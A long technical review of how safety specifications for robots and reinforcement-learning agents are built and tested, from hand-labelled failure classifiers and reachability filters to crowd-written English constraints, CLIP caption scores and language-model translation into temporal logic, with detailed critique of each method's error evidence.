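*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives spilled sweets as an example of a failure that people recognize at once but cannot easily write down. A robot arm must handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. No instrument reports such a spill the way a simulator can report a red square. The researchers recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag without a spill, and 150 of lifting it with one. They then marked the visible failures in the images by hand.

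They used these marks to train a failure classifier ℓ, a small network that outputs a positive number for a safe latent state z and a negative one for a failure. This classifier is the specification, and the people who marked the images wrote it. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also defines failure with a classifier trained on labelled observations.

The classifier reacts only once the sweets are on the table, when it is too late to act. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compute a second quantity:

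V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. V is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter from now on if it acts as safely as it can. Suppose ℓ is +1 while the sweets are in the bag and −1 after a spill. If the robot jerks the bag so hard that a spill is unavoidable, V drops to −1 while ℓ is still +1. At each step, the filter replaces the proposed action if it would lead to a state where V is below a small threshold. In a simulated task with wooden blocks, V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

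This removes the fixed look-ahead. It also removes the exhaustive search, because a reinforcement learning algorithm estimates V inside the world model. The researchers state that their implementation has no formal assurance, since the world model, the classifier or the estimate of V can contain errors.

The researchers measured errors precisely only for a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle. The simulator used the car's true position to label the images in 2,000 runs, and the researchers could compute the correct V. The filter classified 0.3% of states as safe when they were unsafe, and 2.1% as unsafe when they were safe. These figures don't measure errors in the hand-made labels for the sweets.

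In the test with sweets, the researchers counted how often the robot spilled them. A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to stop spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the image network recognized the new bags as similar but the world model could not predict how they would move, which would make even correct labels of little use.

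### Failures missing from the recordings

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a car that never entered a forbidden area. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it wrongly showed the car jumping to a safe place. A classifier would correctly label that predicted image safe.

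To fix this, they also treat unfamiliar predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. If the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the state counts as unsafe regardless of the classifier's output. They set ε using recordings held out from training, so that the filter rarely flags familiar movements.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the stack failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with the new one. However, the new filter overrode 38% of actions instead of 7%, and the robot ran out of time in 8% of runs instead of 1%. The guarantee for ε covers only false alarms about familiar movements. Seo and colleagues note that the model can still be wrong about a movement that counts as familiar,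 and the calibration does not test the failure labels.

*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user, rather than the labeller, choose what counts as a failure. While the robot is running, the user supplies an image of what it should avoid, and every latent state whose similarity to that image exceeds a calibrated threshold counts as a failure. A warehouse owner could then write a specification without labelling a dataset. But a photograph of spilled red sweets on a wooden table doesn't show whether the robot should avoid the spill, the sweets or the table. The similarity measure determines what the robot avoids, which may not be what the owner intended.

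### A simulator labels collisions

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies these ideas to vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The arm must complete its task without touching an obstacle. The labels come from the simulator, which records at each step whether the arm is touching one. Each of the four task groups has 1,500 simulated training runs, half of them with collisions.

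A small network learns from these labels to predict the probability of contact in each of the next eight steps. The robot's policy then trains entirely inside a world model that generates video. Each imagined run gets a risk score, the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and training aims to keep the mean score at or below 0.2. If the mean rises above this limit, the algorithm gives the risk score more weight, so nobody has to guess a fixed penalty in advance.

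*SafeDojo* tests the contact network on unseen runs. Across the four groups, the network has a 91% to 97% probability of scoring a step with contact higher than one without. This ranking measure does not show how many contacts the network misses at a given threshold.

*SafeDojo*'s trained policies completed their tasks without a collision in 53% of simulated runs, compared with 45% for the best competing method. With obstacles in new places, the two methods were nearly equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%. On real robots, *SafeDojo* succeeded safely in 70% of 50 trials and the best competitor in 36%. Collecting the training data did not require real robots to collide with anything.

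In one task, the policy had to lift a bowl from between a small dish and a plate. Its mean predicted cost was 0.101, well within the limit of 0.2, yet the arm touched an obstacle in 28% of test runs. The two figures measure different things, and *SafeDojo* states that meeting the limit in imagination does not establish safety in deployment. The labels record only whether contact occurred, so they don't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

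### How the errors are counted

The sources of the labels differ more than the methods that use them:

| Work | Source of the labels | Amount | Evidence about errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giacobbe and colleagues | Programs the researchers wrote | Every state in 30 runs per analysis | No error rate |
| He and colleagues | Simulator | Every training step | Violations by the agent |
| Nakamura and colleagues, sweets | Researchers, by hand | 1,300 runs, 150 with spills | Spills in 15 runs per controller |
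| Seo and colleagues, Jenga tower | Marks for visible failures in the team's recordings | 720 runs, 90 with failures | Collapses in 50 replayed failures |
| *SafeDojo* | Contact check in the simulator | 1,500 runs per group of tasks | Ranking accuracy on unseen runs |

Counting spills or collapses tests the whole system, but it cannot show whether a failure came from a bad label or a bad prediction. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, offer two measures that isolate the filter. They call an action a hazard if the robot's backup behaviour can no longer prevent a failure afterwards, and they check this by running the backup and recording what happens.

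The first measure limits missed hazards. Suppose an engineer has set aside 99 hazards that the filter has never seen, and the filter gives each a danger score. If the engineer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the filter will accept a new hazard with a probability of at most 5%. This limit holds even for a poor classifier, though a poor classifier typically refuses more safe actions.

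The second measure, the overlap, is the share of safe actions that a filter must refuse to exclude every hazard in the data. Mootz and colleagues calculate it by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells and assuming a filter that makes one decision per cell. If 30 of 100 safe actions fall into cells that also contain a hazard, the filter has to refuse those 30, and the overlap is 30%. In a navigation task with camera images, they compared three ways of using the labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, training the world model itself, and training a separate image network for safety. The separate network had the lowest overlap, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions. A world model learns to predict what happens next, so it may discard details that matter only for safety.

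The 5% limit applies only if new hazards resemble the 99 in the calibration set, and only to events labeled as failures. If the people who marked the spills overlooked sweets that rolled behind the bag, the calibration set would not include those spills, and the filter could accept every action that causes one without exceeding its measured 5%.

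## Crowd workers write the rules in plain English

Engineers and researchers wrote nearly all the rules described so far, as formulas, programs or marked images. A warehouse packer who knows that the robot startles people at the end of an aisle would need an engineer or researcher to turn this into a constraint. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) argue that writing safety criteria as logic or mathematics is expensive and takes expertise, while a robot's users can already state rules in ordinary language. In the published version (2021), which has the same title, they say that this need for expertise limits the adoption of safe reinforcement learning.

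Their example is the sentence "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". The same rule in mathematical form is

Σₜ 1[sₜ ∈ lava] · 1[sₖ ∉ water for every k < t] = 0

Here sₜ is the agent's state at step t, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first factor is 1 when the agent is on lava, and the second is 1 when it had not touched water before that step, so the sum counts the steps on lava that came before the agent touched water. An agent that steps on grass, lava, water and then lava again scores 1 and has broken the rule, because it first stepped on lava before touching water.

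If an engineer wrote the rule in temporal logic as "not lava until water", the formula would also require the agent to reach the water eventually. A packer would be unlikely to notice the difference between this formula and one without this requirement, which supports Yang and colleagues' argument.

### How the sentences were collected

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called HazardWorld. In its grid version, an agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a map scattered with lava, water and grass. In its robot version, a simulated robot drives to a goal among obstacles such as vases, pillars and moving cubes. In each episode, the agent receives one English sentence describing what to avoid.

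Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote the sentences. Each worker saw a description and a picture of the environment, the name of a hazard, and one further piece of information that depended on the kind of rule. The worker then had to explain the situation to another person. The grid version has 984 of these sentences:

| Kind of rule | What the worker received besides the hazard | A worker's sentence | Sentences |
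| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | How many times the agent may touch it, from 0 to 5 | "Four is the most number of times you can touch water" | 432 |
| Distance | The minimum safe distance | "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them" | 262 |
| Sequence | A trigger that makes the hazard dangerous | "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass" | 290 |

The robot version has another 2,381. A keyword-matching script cleaned the collected text, and people then checked the result by hand. In the 2020 version, Yang and colleagues say an undergraduate student removed sentences that were off-topic or did not clearly describe what to avoid, including "good" and "asdf".

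### The rule existed before the sentence

The workers paraphrased specifications that already existed. Software or a researcher had chosen the hazard and the limit, and the workers put them into words. A packer in the same position would be given the words "person" and "one metre" and would write "give people at least a metre of room", with no chance to mention the end of the aisle.

There are few underlying rules. The grid version has 18 budget rules, one for each combination of three hazards and six possible limits, so each rule has 24 phrasings on average. There are at most nine sequence rules, because the trigger and the hazard each come from the same three materials. The lava-before-water sentence is not among them, because it describes a hazard that becomes safe after an event, while the workers' instructions for sequence rules describe a hazard that becomes dangerous.

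The test sentences were new to the agent but expressed the same rules as the training sentences. HazardWorld therefore tests whether an agent understands new wording, not whether it can follow a rule that nobody anticipated.

Yang and colleagues also assume that every sentence corresponds to one particular cost function. The distance example in the table shows how this assumption can fail. Under the instructions to workers, a person standing exactly at the minimum distance is safe, so a sentence that forbids "two steps or less" describes a minimum distance of three. A worker who was given the number two could easily have written that sentence by mistake, and a keyword check would not catch the error. The simulator would still assign costs using the original number, so the agent would learn that "two steps or less" means "less than two steps".

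### From a sentence to a map of forbidden cells

The agent has two parts, a constraint interpreter that reads the rule and a policy network that chooses the actions. Yang and colleagues call the whole method POLCO. In the grid version, it works as follows:

1. A recurrent network, which reads text word by word, turns the sentence into a short list of numbers.
2. The interpreter attaches a copy of this list to each cell of the agent's view, a 7 by 7 grid of its surroundings.
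3. Further layers output a mask, a second 7 by 7 grid with a 1 in every cell that the rule forbids and a 0 elsewhere.
4. A separate recurrent network reads the sentence and estimates the permitted number of violations.
5. The policy network receives the view, the mask, the limit and a running count of violations minus the limit, and it chooses one of four actions.

For sequence rules, the interpreter also has a memory of what the agent has visited. If water becomes dangerous after the agent steps on grass, the mask should be empty until that step and mark the water afterward.

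The interpreter is trained first, on observations from an agent that explores the maps at random. For each observation, the simulator uses the true rule to supply the correct mask and limit, and the interpreter learns to match them. The policy then trains on costs from the interpreter instead of the simulator. Its learning algorithm alternates between a step that increases the reward and a correction that brings the expected cost back towards the limit.

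This first stage has its own safety problem, because the random agent ignores every rule. In the 2020 version, the agent makes 5,000 runs of 200 steps. A random agent tested under budget rules made 17.8 forbidden steps per run, so at that rate the first stage would include about 89,000 forbidden steps. These do no harm in a simulator, but a warehouse owner could not collect data this way.

The same version reports that, on unseen sentences, the interpreter labels 96% of cells correctly for budget rules, 92% for sequence rules and 81% for distance rules. A much simpler method, which counts how often each word accompanies each hazard, reaches 96%, 91% and 65%. For budget and sequence rules, finding the forbidden cells seems to require little more than spotting the name of the hazard. Distance rules require more, and the interpreter mislabels about 9 of the 49 cells in an average view for them.

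### Violations that remained

In the abstract of the published version, Yang and colleagues report rewards up to 11 times higher than those of existing approaches, and 1.8 times fewer violations. The 2020 version gives the absolute numbers for an earlier test, which used new sentences but the same task as in training. The table shows reward and violations per run when no violations were allowed. An agent that collects all three objects earns 6 points before discounting.

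| Agent | Budget: reward / violations | Distance: reward / violations | Sequence: reward / violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random movement | 1.2 / 17.8 | 0.9 / 19.1 | 1.1 / 9.8 |
| Simple network, reward only | 3.6 / 12.1 | 2.2 / 11.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Simple network, cost limit | 0.5 / 4.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 11.3 |
| POLCO's network, reward only | 5.7 / 8.0 | 5.1 / 17.3 | 5.8 / 2.5 |
| POLCO's network, fixed penalty | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 4.5 |
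| POLCO | 5.0 / 1.9 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 5.1 / 1.0 |

The simple network reads the sentence and the view together, without a mask. With a cost limit, it earned 0.5 points under budget rules, while POLCO earned 5.0. The ratio is tenfold partly because the simple network collected almost nothing. POLCO still entered forbidden cells about twice per run under a rule that allowed no visits. Under distance rules, POLCO's reported violation count rounded to zero, but it earned barely more than random movement, so it obeyed mostly by not collecting objects.

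The fixed-penalty row illustrates the problem with penalties that Ray and colleagues describe. With a penalty of one point per violation, the agent rarely broke budget and distance rules, but it also accomplished almost nothing. The simple network broke sequence rules far more often with a cost limit than without one, which is odd and may mean that the two rows were swapped.

The published version adds a harder test, in which the key subtracts 3 points instead of adding them and the agent must learn the new task without any cost signal from the simulator. POLCO again compared well with the other agents, but Yang and colleagues write that its absolute scores leave a lot of room for improvement.

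### Symbols instead of pictures

None of these agents receives camera images. In the grid version, the agent receives a symbol for the contents of each nearby cell. The robot receives 109 numbers, including its position, its speed and measured distances to obstacles. The interpreter has to connect the word "lava" with the symbol for lava, but it never has to recognize lava in a picture because the simulator supplies the symbol. Yang and colleagues leave image observations and more realistic visuals to future work.

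### Language models judge the violations

The interpreter also depends on the simulator for its training labels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes this dependence by using language models already trained on large amounts of text. GPT-3.5 first condenses the rule into a short, clear sentence. A smaller language model then turns this sentence and a written description of the agent's situation into two lists of numbers. The method compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the similarity passes a threshold, set at 0.4 in the grid world and 0.55 in a robot task, the method assigns a cost of 1.

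On a grid with randomly scattered hazards, the method caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. For every 1,000 violations, it would miss 20 and raise about 111 false alarms. On a harder map, where lava covers everything except one winding path, agents broke the rule 3.2 times per episode, compared with 6.8 without the condensing step. Lou and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule, and both did worse than the similarity test. Much stronger models have since replaced those two models, so the comparison may no longer hold.

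The similarity test may mistake a permitted action for a violation. "The agent is standing beside the lava" is about the same thing as "Do not touch the lava", but it does not describe a violation of that rule. Lou and colleagues suspect that their method flags some risky but permitted actions, and that this is why its agents were sometimes safer than agents trained on the true cost. Their rules are also simpler than Yang and colleagues' in what they require the method to track. There are 20 sentences per task, and each names a kind of hazard to avoid. A description of the present moment is enough to judge such a rule, but not one that allows four visits.

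A program produces the written descriptions by filling in the researchers' templates from the agent's observation and action. Lou and colleagues object to ordinary cost functions because their designers must know every harmful object in advance. The same objection applies to the templates. If no template mentions a wet floor, a packer's rule about wet floors can never match a description, however well the language model understands the rule. Lou and colleagues did not test image captioning, which they mention as another way to produce the text, or direct comparison of an image with a caption, which other researchers use.

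Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, handle rules that depend on the whole run. In one example, the agent has 10 health points, loses 3 each time it touches lava, and must not die. A fourth touch would kill it, so the rule implies a limit of three touches without stating it. The researchers train one network on the agent's history and another on text, so that the representation of a run is close to those of the rules it breaks. Another component spreads the cost of a violation over the earlier steps that led to it. Their agents broke rules up to four times less often than agents trained on the true cost, which arrives only when the violation happens. But to build the training pairs, a person or program has to identify which rules each run broke, and the observations are again lists of numbers.

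### One filter for many sentences

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) combines camera images with free-form rules for robot arms. It extends the filters of Nakamura and colleagues, which have one fixed definition of failure. The new filter takes both the images and a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid a certain object, so its assessment of the same scene can change with the rule.

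A pretrained vision-language model combines the images, the sentence and the robot's joint readings into 2,048 numbers. As in the earlier filters, a second network predicts whether the robot could still avoid a failure after the proposed action. If the action does not pass, the filter samples others and picks the passing action closest to the original. In simulated pick-and-place, table-wiping and block-stacking tasks, Tabbara and colleagues found fewer violations and partial transfer to rules absent from training. The new rules belonged to the same families as the training rules, so the test does not cover every kind of rule a user might write.

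Tabbara and colleagues report that including the rule in the robot's instructions can have little effect, because current policies may not follow safety instructions unlike those in their training data. They also describe two navigation systems from 2025. In Santos and colleagues' system, a vision-language model updates the set of forbidden places and the software recomputes the filter. In Feng, Zhang and Bansal's system, a language model translates the instruction into a structured specification.

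Training the new filter still requires a failure function, which determines whether a situation breaks a given English rule. Tabbara and colleagues at first assume that the user supplies this function. For a rule about a fixed obstacle, an engineer can compute it from the positions and shapes of the objects, so the English rule again depends on a formal one. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this does not work for a spilled liquid or a heavy item on a fragile surface, so they tested eleven vision-language models as judges. They showed each model a view of the scene and a view from the robot's wrist, and asked whether the robot had disturbed an object it was instructed to avoid.

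## A vision-language model scores danger from captions

Tabbara and colleagues' judges answered a question about each scene. In another method, a researcher writes a few captions describing safe and dangerous scenes, and a vision-language model scores how closely each camera frame resembles them. Training uses the score as a reward, a cost or a weight. Nobody has to write a formula, build a detector or label a frame, so the captions and the model together are the specification.

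The model is usually CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP contains one neural network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two networks together on images and their captions, so that an image and its caption produce similar lists. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) gives the basic formula, in which the reward at each step is the cosine similarity between the lists for the current frame and for a sentence describing the goal. Researchers call the model "frozen" because they do not train it further on the task. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, trained their constraint interpreter on the simulator's correct answers.

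### The appeal of captions

*VLM-RL* (2024) combines sentences describing what the car should do and sentences describing what it should avoid. It reports a 10.5% lower collision rate and a 104.6% higher route completion rate than earlier methods in the driving simulator CARLA.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VL-SAFE*, illustrate the idea with a car approaching a stopped school bus while children cross the road. No collision has happened, so an ordinary cost function may assign zero cost, and its designer may never have thought of the stop sign on the side of the bus. Qu and colleagues expect a vision-language model to interpret the scene and give it a low safety score. They scored recorded drives this way and trained a world model with the scores as "ground truths".

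A later version, renamed VLM-SAFE, replaced CLIP with Qwen-VL-8B, a model that writes text, and gave it a scoring scale. An empty highway scores 1.0, a pedestrian near the kerb 0.5, a red light 0.3 and an imminent crash 0.1 or less. Adding these scores to a constrained learner lowered the average cost in all six groups of simulated driving tasks, for example from 21.6 to 18.8 on a four-lane road. However, the agent completed only 20% of the four-lane routes and 1% of the navigation routes.

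The scores generally fell as the simulator's measure of risk rose, but they could stay high in the most dangerous frames, where a crash was imminent or had already happened. Qu and colleagues note that the model sees only the view ahead, and that some of the few crashes in their data came from behind. So they capped the score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's risk measure exceeded 0.9. They call 0.4 the "danger" level, but on their scale it is the score for a yellow light. The cap also relies on a hand-built risk measure, and that kind of rule might have missed the school bus.

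### A promise of early warning

A simulator typically assigns a cost only after the car has touched something. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) argues that this is too late for a racing car and that CLIP can detect danger before the collision. The main test environment is FormulaOne, a simulated racetrack with barriers. The policy drives using numerical measurements, and only CLIP receives the images.

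Four captions describe safe driving, such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and four describe danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The agent receives a reward bonus based on the average similarity to the safe captions. The average similarity to the danger captions helps set the multiplier, the weight that the learning algorithm puts on cost.

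Tetteh and Fleming's clearest gain came in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with three levels of difficulty. They call a run catastrophic if its cost exceeds four times the limit. On the medium level, the share of catastrophic runs fell from 41% to 26%. On the racetrack, they reported that only their full method earned a substantial reward while keeping the cost within the limit in most training runs. Replacing CLIP with the much larger Qwen2-VL-7B cut the reward from 48.4 to 8.2 without reducing the cost. They concluded that the method worked because of "visual semantics of impending danger".

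### A confidence without a direction

Let s₊ be a frame's average similarity to the safe captions and s₋ its average similarity to the dangerous ones. The method calculates a margin m and a confidence κ:

m = s₊ − s₋

κ = |2σ(100m) − 1|, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The confidence κ measures how far a frame leans towards safety or danger, but not which way it leans. If m is 0.01, the frame leans towards the safe captions, σ(1) is 0.731, and κ is 0.46. If m is −0.01, the frame leans towards danger, σ(−1) is 0.269, and 2σ − 1 is −0.46. Because κ is the absolute value, it is again 0.46.

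The confidence scales the bonus, which is 0.1 × κ × (s₊ + 1)/2 per step. If the safe similarity is 0.25 and the dangerous one is 0.24, the bonus is 0.029. Swapping the two similarities still gives 0.029, so an agent earns the same in a frame that looks slightly dangerous as in one that looks slightly safe. The margin is positive in 99% of steps from the driver's viewpoint on the racetrack, so the problem seldom arises there, but the margin is positive less often from other cameras.

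### What the signal added

In September, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, reported new results for the method. The gain in MetaDrive had moved to a different level:

| MetaDrive level | Catastrophic runs in the June paper, without → with captions | Catastrophic runs in the September paper, without → with captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% |
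| Medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% |

The September tests used more runs, and the drop of 12 percentage points on the hard level appeared in nine of ten matched pairs of training runs. This is the best evidence that the method can help, but the size of the gain is uncertain because two sets of agents trained with the same settings differed by about 7 to 8 points on each level. Some of the gain may also come from agents being inactive. On the hard level, 28.6% of runs with the caption bonus had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without the bonus.

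The June paper wrongly described its test scenarios as held out from training. The simulator divides each scenario number by 10,000 and keeps the remainder, so test scenario 10,007 was training scenario 7. Both methods had this advantage, so the comparison between them still stands, but it doesn't measure how either performs on unfamiliar roads.

The multiplier was supposed to supply the early warning, but it had almost no effect. Its update adds the caption term to the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. With an average danger score of 0.624, a reference level of 0.5 and a weight of 0.01, the caption term is about 0.0012, while the typical gap between cost and limit was 15. The method also averages the danger score over a whole training epoch, which removes any record of when the score rose. Tetteh and Fleming point out that this would happen even with a perfect danger signal.

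Most of the substantial reward on the racetrack came from the bonus. At a similarity of 0.25 and full confidence, the bonus is 0.0625 per step, or about 62 points over 1,000 steps. Agents without the confidence weight had a recorded return of about 64. One group of agents with the weight had a return of 31.8 in training but earned 0.06 from the task when tested without the bonus. None of the 1,000 test runs on the track completed any of its seven stages, and the agents with lower costs had largely just driven less.

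Tetteh and Fleming also compared the CLIP scores of frames shortly before a contact with those of other frames. All the scores tended to be lower before a contact, including the danger score, which was meant to rise. A score that tends to fall before a contact still carries some information, and the group's next paper examines where that information comes from.

### Testing the score on drives it did not influence

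Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in their October audit *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, used driving policies trained without CLIP and scored the drives afterwards. This separation matters because an agent trained on the score might learn to avoid the frames that lower it. The remaining crashes would then be mostly ones the score had missed, making the score look worse than it was.

The first analysis covers three policies, 180 runs and 130 contacts, each preceded by at least 20 steps without contact. The researchers compared the score shortly before each contact with the score at contact-free moments in the same run. They also matched the moments by the distance and direction of the nearest hazard, and by the distance and time to any hazard ahead.

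The confidence dropped by roughly 0.8 standard deviations about 20 steps before contact and stayed low. Matching the position of the hazards hardly changed this result, so the score does carry advance information. This may be because CLIP recognizes an approaching barrier, or because the car is already skewed or off course and the frame no longer resembles the scene that all eight captions share, a racing car on a track.

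The drop was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and 0.34 when it was near, and the second figure is not clearly different from zero. This is the opposite of what we would expect if CLIP recognized barriers, since the drop should then be largest when a barrier is close. The comparison is only suggestive because it rests on three policies, the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and Tetteh and Fleming did not test the difference. In another analysis, the estimated drop shrank from 0.80 with three policies to 0.45 with ten.

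### The racecar is made of cheese

Changing the captions gives clearer evidence. The researchers replaced the four safe captions and scored the same stored frames again. The table shows how the average similarity to each set of captions changed before contact, in standard deviations:

| Captions | Example | Change before contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original safe captions | "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 |
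| Negated captions | "the racecar is not centered on the track and is not driving safely" | −0.51 |
| Absurd captions | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 |
| Unrelated captions | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 |

The negated captions mean the opposite of the originals, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95. The result for the absurd captions is just short of statistical significance. CLIP seems to respond much more to a caption's subject than to what is stated about it.

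Among the individual danger captions, similarity to "the racecar is off the track and unsafe" fell by 0.53 before a contact, when it should have risen. Similarity to the two captions that mention a crash or collision without describing the track showed no clear change.

Tetteh and Fleming then scored each frame against the average of all eight captions, which doesn't distinguish safe from dangerous. Before contact, this score dropped by 0.42 and the margin dropped by 0.58. The first drop was 73% as large as the second, so the average alone would have given a warning nearly as strong. The 73% compares the sizes of two separate drops and is not a share of the margin, because the average contributes nothing to the margin. If each caption's list of numbers is written as t̄ + δᵢ, where t̄ is the average of all eight, the margin adds four captions and subtracts four, so t̄ cancels out and only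 the differences δᵢ remain.

The division into safe and dangerous captions did make some difference. The researchers tried all 70 ways to split the eight captions into two groups of four. The original split produced the third-largest drop, compared with an average of 0.11 over all splits. The scores for the captions about the car's position on the track changed most, so the split may be useful because it separates "centered" from "off the track" rather than safety from collisions. Counting the edges in an image, which requires no language model, gave about two-thirds of the margin's effect, and the researchers could not establish from the data that the margin was better.

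### Four cameras, one drive

The researchers also rendered the same moments from four cameras, so only the viewpoint differed. They repeated this in two other simulated tasks, CarButton1 and PointGoal1, with captions written for each task. The table shows the change in confidence before the agent touched or entered a hazard. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Environment | Agent's view | Chase camera | Near overhead | Far overhead |
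| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FormulaOne | −0.45* | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| CarButton1 | −0.22* | −0.15* | −0.22* | −0.12 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.58* | −0.36* |

No camera was informative in all three. In MetaDrive, where the method had used a view from above, Tetteh and Fleming averaged the results over 416 contacts and found no change before contact.

They had predicted that the agent's own view would work best everywhere. After results on PointGoal1 contradicted this, they considered whether its hazards, flat discs on the floor, were too hard to see from the agent's height. They raised the discs to 60 centimetres, which changed the images but not the agent's path. The agent's view did not become clearly more informative. They have no rule for predicting which camera will work, so an engineer who moves a camera has to retest the score, even if the captions and the robot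 stay the same.

### A constant instead of a score

The method could still be useful if it reduces crashes, whatever its mechanism. To test whether it does, Tetteh and Fleming trained new agents on the hard level of MetaDrive. One group received the confidence calculated from the current frame, a second received a fixed value of 0.85, and a third received confidence values recorded in a different run.

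| Confidence used in the bonus | Training runs | Catastrophic test runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | 10 | 28.1% |
| Calculated from the current frame | 10 | 19.2% |
| Fixed at 0.85 | 15 | 17.6% |
| Recorded in a different run | 15 | 21.0% |

The constant did about as well as the score, but this does not prove that they are equivalent. The constant did significantly better than no bonus (p = 0.036), but the improvement was smaller than the effect the experiment could reliably detect.

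Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the gain can arise without visual information that changes from frame to frame. This conclusion may be slightly too strong. In the September formula, the confidence multiplies a term that contains the safe similarity, which also comes from the current frame. If the October agents used the same formula, the constant replaced the confidence but not the similarity. The similarity has little effect, though, because changing it by 0.02 changes the bonus by less than 2%.

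A lower collision rate cannot validate the captions as a specification, because it measures the behavior of the trained agent. Even if CLIP recognizes no hazards, an agent can crash less because it moves less, because a steady bonus changes how it learns, or because one set of training runs happened to go well.

Suppose an engineer writes the captions "the robot is moving safely along a clear aisle" and "the robot is about to hit a worker", and collisions fall by a third. The drop would not prove that the system recognizes packers, though the warehouse owner could easily think so. The score may mainly measure how much a frame looks like a warehouse aisle. If so, a packer standing in an ordinary aisle may hardly affect it, while a new poster on the wall may lower it. The margin also does not give a distance with a known error, which a proof like Hunt and colleagues' would need.

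### Larger and newer models

The audit covers only three models, two versions of CLIP and Qwen2-VL-7B. Most of the controls used the smaller CLIP. In that model, the average similarity between a safe caption and a dangerous one is 0.883, the same as between two safe captions, so the two groups are hard to tell apart. The larger CLIP separates them better, and its danger score rose by 0.84 standard deviations before contact. The smaller model's danger score also rose when Tetteh and Fleming replaced the eight captions with two short labels, "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision". They did not repeat the caption changes with the larger model, so it is unknown whether its score rose because of the hazards.

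*DrivingBench* (2026) tested whether four frontier models could steer a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a parking lot, using camera frames. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 never got past the halfway point. Finishing the course is far beyond what CLIP can do, but it does not show that a model's danger ratings are accurate.

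*RiskCueBench* (2026) comes closer by testing whether models recognize a risk from early signs in a video. In one case, the car in front brakes suddenly while the camera car keeps approaching. Google's Gemini mentioned the braking but reported no risk, because no crash was visible. In another case, it labeled an ordinary lane change dangerous because of a slippery road that did not exist. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) also tests timing. A model must give a single warning during a driving video, as soon as the risk is recognizable and before the collision.

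*HazardArena* (2026) uses a control similar to the audit's matched moments. It gives robot policies pairs of scenes that require nearly the same movements, one safe and one hazardous, so a failure in the hazardous scene is unlikely to result from poor motor control. It also tests protections, including a vision-language model that checks the robot's behaviour as it acts, but this check has the same blind spots as the model. An engineer who wants to use a newer model as a safety score can test for such blind spots before training by scoring recorded drives with negated captions and with footage from a second camera.

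## Language models translate requirements into temporal logic

An engineer can read a formula to see exactly what it forbids, which is not possible when captions and a vision-language model together form the specification. Several recent systems use a language model to translate requirements from English into formulas. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) connects such a translation to images. A language model turns an English sentence into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. A vision-language model then identifies which predicates hold in each image, and the automaton uses these results to track what has happened so far.

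### From a sentence to an automaton

In one of Parac and Ardon's tasks, an agent on an 8 by 8 grid must visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order and always avoid triangles. The language model, Gemma-4-31B, first lists predicates for the task, such as "the agent is on a red object" and "the agent is on a triangle". It then writes a reward machine, an automaton that gives out rewards as it changes state. A machine for this task changes state when the agent reaches a red object, then a blue one, then a green one, which ends the episode in success. Reaching a triangle at any point instead moves the machine to a rejecting state and ends the episode in failure. Software can also compile temporal logic formulas into such machines.

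Because the machine tracks the past, the vision-language model only has to check what is true at a given moment, such as whether the agent's cell contains a circle. The same Gemma model also does this.

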